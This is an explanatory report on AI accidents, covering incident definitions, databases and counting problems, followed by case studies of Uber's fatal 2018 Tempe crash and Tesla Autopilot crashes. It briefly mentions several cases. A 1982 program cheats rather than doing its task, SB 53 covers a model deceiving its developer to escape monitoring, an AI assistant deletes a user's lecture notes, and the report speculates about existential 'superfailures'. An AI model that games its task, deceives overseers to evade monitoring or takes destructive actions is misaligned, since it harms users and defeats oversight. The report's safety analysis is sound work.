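# AI accidents in narrow systems, and what they show about using AI across many tasks

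## What counts as an AI accident, and how the record was compiled

An AI accident is an event in which software that takes over a human judgement, such as how to steer a car or whether a benefit claim is valid, helps cause unintended harm. Such accidents have killed people on the roads, lost fortunes in minutes and led governments to falsely accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. Nearly all the best-documented cases involve software built for a single task. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it, are now spreading through offices and homes, and the same model can draft a contract and answer a patient's question. This report examines what failures in single-task software can show about a system used for many tasks.

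Any conclusion about what AI accidents show depends on the record of past failures. Researchers, volunteers and international bodies compiled that record under different definitions, mostly from press reports.

### The vocabulary

A *narrow system* is software built to do one kind of task, such as a spam filter or the satellite navigation in a car. A *general-purpose model* is a single trained model that people use for many different tasks. For example, the same chatbot can write a letter of complaint and plan a holiday.

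An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, whatever the cause. An *AI accident* is an incident in which nobody intended the harm. If a navigation program directs a lorry towards a bridge that is too low for it, that is an accident, even if a police officer stops the lorry in time. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty someone's bank account, that is an incident but not an accident, because the fraudster intended the harm.

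*Exposure* is how often people use a system: routes planned, emails sorted, miles driven. Divide the number of failures by the exposure and the result is the *failure rate*, so a spam filter that hides 2 wanted messages in every 10,000 it sorts fails once in 5,000. Each of those hidden messages is a *false positive*, a case that the system flags and should not have flagged. The household version is the smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast. *Consequence* is the harm that one failure does, including how hard it is to undo; a hidden newsletter costs nothing, while a hidden job offer may be gone for good. Rate and consequence both enter into what safety engineers call risk, which the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains as a function of an event's probability and its severity. (The OECD is an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries.)

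In a *common-cause failure*, one shared fault causes many failures, as when a bad map update misdirects every driver in a city on the same morning. Other failures come from using a system outside its *operating conditions*, the circumstances its designers built it for. For a robot lawnmower, these might be dry, level grass. Engineers who work on self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain". *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built on and the cases it is used on, as when a four-year-old uses a speech recogniser trained on adults. In *automation complacency*, people who supervise a machine that usually works pay less and less attention to it, as when a driver who has followed the navigation voice for years stops reading the road signs.

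### The timeline of 2016

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) contains one of the first attempts at a systematic list of AI accidents. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; his co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke. The list's sixteen entries begin in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that failed to solve real-world problems. In 1982, a program designed to make discoveries found a way to cheat instead, and in 1983 an early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. In 2015, image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas, and in 2016 a security robot on patrol collided with a child.

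Yampolskiy aimed to include only failures of the intelligence that a system was meant to have. He left out accidents he attributed to ordinary software faults or industrial robots, because he considered the machine's intelligence irrelevant to them. He also left out failures caused deliberately, including by hacking. He listed each kind of failure only once, at its first occurrence, although he notes that the same problems often recur in later years.

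The list does not keep strictly to these rules. One entry for 2015 is a robot in a car plant that grabbed and killed a man, which looks like the sort of industrial accident Yampolskiy meant to exclude. The harms also vary widely, from a Go program's loss of a single game to the nuclear false alarm. Sixteen hand-picked entries cannot establish the exponential trend Yampolskiy sees in the timeline, even though ten of them fall in 2015 and 2016, especially since he drew on the news at a time when, by his own account, hardly a day passed without a story about AI.

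Yampolskiy draws two general claims from the list, and they have lasted longer than the list itself. The first is that a narrow system, "an AI designed to do X[,] will eventually fail to do X." He grants that this may sound trivial, but he uses it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not. The second claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs across many domains. Yampolskiy treats AGI as containing every narrow AI, and concludes that it "will exhibit a superset of failures", which includes all the failures of the narrow systems. He also expects more complicated failures, which arise when narrow ones combine, and new "superfailures" that might threaten human existence. The first claim gives no rate or deadline, and the second assumes that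 a general system is a bundle of narrow ones. Both need testing against cases, as does the older theory that complex, tightly linked systems make some accidents "normal".

### Fixed rules and the border of AI

AI failures are hard to count because people disagree about what counts as AI. Yampolskiy (2016) notes that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" (an instruction of the form "if this, then do that") is a narrow AI, and all its bugs are AI failures. Hardly anyone goes that far, but no definition satisfies everyone, partly because what people call AI changes with fashion. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's pioneers: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." It also points out that far fewer companies describe their products as AI during an "AI winter",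 a period when interest in the field collapses.

They included a wide range of systems. Their examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, and traffic cameras in New Orleans that ticketed parked cars for speeding. They also include a company's personnel software, which wrongly marked an employee as superfluous and then carried out the dismissal while nobody could stop it. People who curate such cases today have the same difficulty deciding what counts. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, has no fixed boundary between algorithms and intelligence, and its editors work from a set of rules that grows as new cases come in. According to the instructions for the people who classify its records, it is sometimes difficult to judge whether an AI system was involved at all.

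Several famous cases of automated harm, especially in finance and public administration, involved simple rules written by people. They belong in the record because they show what happens when an organisation automates decisions at scale. The system applies the same rule to every case, faster than anyone can review the results, so a mistake in the rule is repeated in every case it affects. A false accusation does the same harm to a person whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it. But these cases are much weaker evidence about faults that come from training, which fixed rules don't have. In an often-told story, which Yampolskiy repeats, a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead.

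### Accident, carelessness and intent

Scott and Yampolskiy sort failures along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The kind of harm, and who suffers it | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural; to individuals, corporations or communities |
| Agency | How far people meant it to happen | Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious |
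| Preventability | How hard it would have been to avoid | Trivial, some difficulty, great difficulty, unpreventable |
| Lifecycle stage | Where in the product's life the failure entered | Concept, design, development, testing, operation, decommissioning |

For example, Scott and Yampolskiy classify an accident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray as physically harmful to individuals, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and a matter of testing. They admit that their judgments of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

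Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if someone could have foreseen it but did not. Engineers commonly call both accidents. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom Scott and Yampolskiy quote, defines an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". This wider sense is more useful here because official inquiries into automated systems tend to find that somebody could have foreseen the problem, so the narrow sense would exclude most of the cases worth studying. The wider sense also includes some of what Scott and Yampolskiy call intentional failures, where people acted deliberately but hoped for a more benign result.

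Another tradition looks for the causes of accidents in the technical system itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defines an accident as a case in which a system deployed for a task its designers had in mind produced harmful and unexpected results. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that this draws attention to the design and away from the organisation around it. One of their examples is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the tool worked from official guidelines and journal articles. The project closed without any physician trusting the tool enough to use it on actual patients, a failure that no bug explains. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the reported causes of such failures are hardly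 ever technical malfunctions. A handful of cases, chosen to match the categories they criticise, is thin support for "hardly ever", but their warning matters for anyone compiling a record, because a search for malfunctions alone would miss accidents in which the software worked roughly as its makers expected but people used or responded to it in ways they did not expect.

### Two databases

The AI Incident Database grew out of lists like Yampolskiy's. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes its founding under the Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies and non-profit organisations. McGregor modelled it on aviation, where investigators file every crash and close call in a shared archive that airlines and manufacturers learn from. Yampolskiy was among the first contributors. Incident 1 is listed under his name and concerns inappropriate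 videos on YouTube Kids, which he had already included in his timeline for 2015.

Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what each report describes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They reject forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and routine outages, but accept deliberate misuse as well as unintended failure, so the database holds far more than accidents. They also record allegations without deciding whether they are true. In an early round of classification, coders for the database judged 72 incidents to be accidents. They found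 that harm had occurred in 41 cases and was narrowly avoided in 15, and they could not tell in 44.

An incident has to be an event, so general worries, called "issues", don't count. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue two years after the database launched. The database held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports as of March 2026, and by the end of July the numbering had reached 1,618. According to Atherton (2026), who edits the database, the 148 numbers added between May and July include a concentrated batch from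 Kosovo and older events that the editors had only then worked through. A jump in the total may therefore reflect which events the editors worked through more than any change in how often incidents happen.

The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and the models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Articles that appear more than four days apart may enter as separate events, so an accident that stays in the news can be counted several times. Around mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312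 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

By 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. Its entries explain part of the gap between the two collections. The monitor's software had classified a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs as an incident. It had classified a forecast of job losses in Germany over fifteen years as a hazard, along with Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres.

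Definitions differ as much as methods. If a delivery robot rolled towards a child until a passer-by dragged it back, the editors of the AI Incident Database would log a near harm. If the robot's own brakes had stopped it, they would usually log nothing, because a built-in safeguard had worked. Under the OECD's definitions, the event is at most a hazard. The European Union's AI Act, which obliges companies to report "serious incidents", leaves out near misses, according to a comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). California's SB 53 covers only a few grave kinds of event, though one of them, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, can qualify before anyone is harmed. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025.

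### Why the counts give no failure rate

A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Mengesha and colleagues want to separate these three factors, of which only the last is a failure rate.

The most obvious problem is reporting. An event enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI as a cause and makes a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who will report it, and the database must pick up the report and find it within scope. A credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may meet none of these conditions, while a chatbot that shocks an American customer and goes viral meets them all. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, identifies the same bias towards large, English-speaking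 companies. Slow harms are also under-reported. Growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, is likely to be under-counted in the 1,331 cases involving children behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), because it rarely produces a single event to report.

These distortions also change over time, because the press reports more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer once AI becomes routine and reporters lose interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says that both effects are real but that under-reporting is probably much larger.

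What counts as one incident is also unsettled. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own through other software), gives each event one record regardless of how many victims it had. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. So the OECD's monitor has one entry for an AI assistant that deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered, and it might also have one entry for a benefits office that wrongly accused twenty thousand people.

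The record can't give a rate of accidents per use of AI, because nobody keeps a count of total use. Aviation has such a count in passenger miles, which is why McGregor, praising the industry, can report that deaths per passenger mile fell 81-fold between 1970 and 2020. The OECD divides its AI incidents by the volume of AI news, and that ratio has fallen, but the volume of news has no fixed relation to the volume of use.

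Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which the number of accidents rose while the rate fell. They studied conversations between Americans and chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimated the true totals from OpenAI's published figures on its users and models and from web traffic data. On those estimates, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on these subjects rose from about 4 million to about 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

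These numbers are uncertain because they extend one company's self-reported data to all its competitors, and the researchers' own model gives only 58.6 per cent weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. Still, the sixfold rise in recorded incidents is compatible with a falling failure rate, which the database alone could not have shown.

One approach borrows from epidemiology. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines incident reports with proxies for exposure, a correction for late reporting, and search statistics that help separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. An authority that collects reports of failures itself, together with a reliable figure for use, is better than any proxy, but few fields have both. Driving comes closest. Regulators in the United States require reports of crashes involving automated cars, the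 companies announce the miles their cars have driven, and federal investigators examine the worst collisions second by second.

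## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software to test automated driving. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old employee, sat in the driver's seat and was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

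The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's video and data logs. The logs show what the software calculated at each stage, so an outsider can trace its errors.

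Nothing on the car had broken, and the system reported no fault during the trip. The car was also within the operating conditions that Uber had set. The software drove only on routes that Uber had mapped beforehand, and this one was an 11.2-mile loop that the company's test cars had covered about 50,000 times. Uber allowed testing there at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in anything but heavy rain or snow. On the night of the crash, the road was dry, the street lights were on and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

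### From detection to impact

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light. The software combined their signals to detect objects and label each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where each object would go and planned the car's path to avoid it. Below is a slightly condensed version of the NTSB's timeline for Herzberg.

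| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | None |
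| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

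Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, towards its lane. The software never predicted this because of how it worked out paths. It combined an object's past positions (its tracking history) with a goal that depended on the object's label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the usual goal was to continue along the lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It couldn't calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stand still. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software began tracking her movement again, but it assigned vehicles and bicycles a goal further along the road, and she was walking across it. Its predictions therefore alternated between her standing still and her moving in the wrong direction, neither of which put her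 in front of the car. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would have only partly helped Uber's software predict her path. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their observed speed and direction that they would cross the road there, as long as it kept labelling them pedestrians. It never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that didn't account for jaywalkers, but it doesn't explain how the location affected the label.

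Uber's operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers during tests, and their training included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. So the company prepared its operators for people crossing in the middle of a block, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. When an emergency arose, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car gave no audible or visual alert when it began.

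Uber adopted the delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Uber's records show 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say whether sudden braking played a part in any of these collisions.

After the one-second delay, the software applied the maximum permitted braking only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Herzberg's case the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car had lost some speed by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

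Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which is about 28 metres at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and 7 m/s².

This calculation assumes a level road, full braking from the first instant and no time for the software to process what the sensors detected. The braking assumption matters most, because Uber limited how fast braking could build up. With that limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres. Even so, the car could have stopped short of Herzberg if it had begun braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel up the next lane. The calculation also assumes that the software could predict the collision at first detection,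 which nobody could expect when Herzberg was only about three metres from the central reservation.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, judging by its logged speeds. The car could no longer stop within Uber's limits. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But if the braking had built up at the permitted rate, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference in this crash.

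### The person in the driver's seat

Uber relied on Vasquez to make up for these limits. It required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, with nothing blocking the view.

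Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood in for Herzberg, and reported seeing her from 194 metres. That figure is generous, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. In Uber's video, the street looks much darker, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video.

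A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

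Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. Marc Green, an expert witness on driver behaviour, reports in *Death By Uber 4*, his critique of the investigation, that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

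The NTSB considers Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cites studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and its own inquiry into the grounding of a passenger ship. In these settings, people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never reprimanded her, and rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

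One person's behaviour can't show how much of this was complacency and how much was ordinary rule-breaking, especially as Vasquez put the phone in the console before the drive began. Uber's disciplinary records show that it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber caught them even though managers seldom checked the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The records can't show how often operators broke the ban, but they do show that the problem went beyond one operator and that Uber knew of it. The NTSB had already blamed inattention and overreliance in crashes of privately owned cars running Tesla's Autopilot.

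### Safeguards removed one after another

The Volvo's factory-installed City Safety system was designed to prevent such a collision by warning the driver of an obstacle ahead and braking if the driver did not react. It switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

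Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results call for some caution, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. Volvo also specified the system for pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of Uber's car. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that in some respects Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it had replaced.

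Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. This let the company put more cars on the road, but it removed a colleague who could notice hazards and whose presence would have discouraged most people from watching television. It also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

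Reviewing footage from the camera facing the operator could have reduced the risk, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing self-driving cars with an operator on board.

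Most of these decisions made sense in isolation, but they depended on one another. Suppressing the brakes was tolerable if an alert person could step in, but Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept Vasquez alert and rarely used the video that would have shown she wasn't. In the 50,000 earlier runs, Uber had tested the software together with its supervisors, so those runs could not show how the software would perform when the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

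### The probable cause, and an objection

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system, as her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Tests had found methamphetamine in her blood, and signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing there. The reservation's brick pattern looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced it with rocks.

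Green thinks that the NTSB put the causes in the wrong order. In its report, the NTSB explains that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines and that Uber gave Vasquez that task, yet it names her lapse as the cause and the company's decisions only as contributing factors. He argues that Uber had far more time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash than Vasquez did. He suspects that transport agencies tend to name whoever had the last chance to avoid a collision as the cause, and points out that the NTSB did not apply this rule consistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close to the impact, but the NTSB listed the crossing as a contributing factor and left out the software's failure.

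Green goes further and claims that it made no difference that Vasquez looked away, since most drivers would have hit a person in dark clothes who appeared in such an unlikely place. This is much harder to accept, because he infers it from general research on drivers and automation, whereas the NTSB had sight-line measurements and investigators who had seen the street under the same lighting. Some attentive drivers might have reacted too late, but a driver who looks up one second before impact has almost no chance of reacting in time.

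Green's objection to the order of causes is stronger, and the NTSB's recommendations support it. The NTSB issued six: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. It did not recommend that operators pay more attention. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, took a position close to Green's. He refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable", and he attributed automation complacency to Uber as well as to Vasquez, since the company had withdrawn the second operator when testing seemed to be going well. The crash was still an accident in the wider sense of the word, which covers foreseeable harm that nobody intended.

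### What changed, and the criminal case

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

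Uber changed the software at nearly every point where it had failed. The new version kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression of braking, let the car brake hard to lessen a collision it couldn't avoid, and let braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's City Safety system now stayed on. In less than a year, engineers had resolved the incompatibility that had justified switching it off, by moving Uber's radars to a different frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

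In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. However, it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time, so this result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she met her probation conditions.

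## Tesla's Autopilot, 2016–2026

Tesla's customers must supervise Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, whenever they switch it on, which is the same job Uber's operator in Tempe was paid to do. By the end of 2023, about two million cars in the United States had Autopilot, and their crashes form a much larger record than a test fleet could produce. One kind of fatal crash happened again after federal investigators had explained the first.

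### What Autopilot did and what drivers had to do

Autopilot combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Autosteer detects lane markings and keeps the car in its lane. Together they make Autopilot a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over whenever necessary.

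According to *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB's report on a 2019 crash, Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, with no cross traffic. But Autosteer worked on any road with adequate lane markings. To check that drivers were paying attention, the car measured the turning force, or torque, that they applied to the wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a warning and then escalated. Torque is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

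### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck turning left across the highway. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the crash, and EHS Today (2017), a workplace safety magazine, reports that Brown had rarely touched the wheel. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way, killing its 50-year-old driver.

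| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Movement of the truck | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing the car's lanes from a farm driveway |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 minutes of the trip | The last 9.9 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | 25 seconds of those 37 minutes | No torque detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
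| Braking by the driver | None | None |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate | Did not activate |

Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to handle crossing traffic or prevent crashes at high speed. Emergency braking required matching detections of an obstacle from the camera and the radar. At Delray Beach, the camera system did not track the truck consistently, and its data never matched the radar's. The cruise control detected no vehicle ahead in its lane, so it held 69 mph until impact.

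The warning about hands on the wheel could not have helped either. At 69 mph it appeared only after about 25 seconds without torque on the wheel, and the driver had switched on Autosteer less than ten seconds before the crash.

The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention to overreliance on automation. The evidence is much stronger for Williston, where Brown had kept his hands off the wheel for most of a long drive. At Delray Beach, the NTSB inferred inattention from the lack of braking, steering and wheel torque. Phone records showed no call or text, and the driver's wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. The car had been driving itself for only ten seconds, which is hardly long enough for his attention to fade, so any overreliance must have been a habit from earlier trips.

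According to the NTSB, an attentive driver at Delray Beach would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. But security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only after that. At 69 mph, a car covers about 123 metres in four seconds and needs about 68 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², which leaves less than two seconds to react. Braking too late to stop would still have given the trailer more time to clear the lane.

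### The NTSB's advice and Tesla's answer

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 systems limit each system to the conditions it was designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The other five described what they were doing or planned to do. By January 2020, when the NTSB published its Delray Beach report, Tesla had still not formally responded. It had, however, made the warnings more frequent and begun locking drivers out of Autopilot after too many warnings in one trip.

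Tesla addressed the first recommendation during the NTSB's inquiry into another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, in 2018. It said that limits on operating conditions did not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." On this view, Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

A Level 2 driver is responsible for the whole task, including the choice of road, so the safeguard against using the system on the wrong road is the driver's attention. But the NTSB had found that people are poor at monitoring automation. Tesla's own manual set out the conditions the system was intended for, and the Delray Beach road fell well outside them, with 34 side roads and driveways along the five miles around the crash site. According to the NTSB, Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road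 they were on, so it was technically possible to restrict them to the intended roads.

The NTSB named the same two probable causes for both crashes: the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. In 2017 it named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. In 2020 it added Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate, and criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it had asked NHTSA to develop a way of checking that manufacturers restricted their systems. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would use its powers if it found a trend of safety defects, which in practice meant waiting for crashes to accumulate.

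### How NHTSA analysed 956 crashes

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot in 2016, after the Williston crash, and opened a new inquiry in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles and other obstacles at the scenes of earlier incidents. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* includes one such crash, in Culver City, California, in 2018, in which a car on partial automation ran into the back of a stopped fire truck. In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, of whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the conclusions, and the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains the method.

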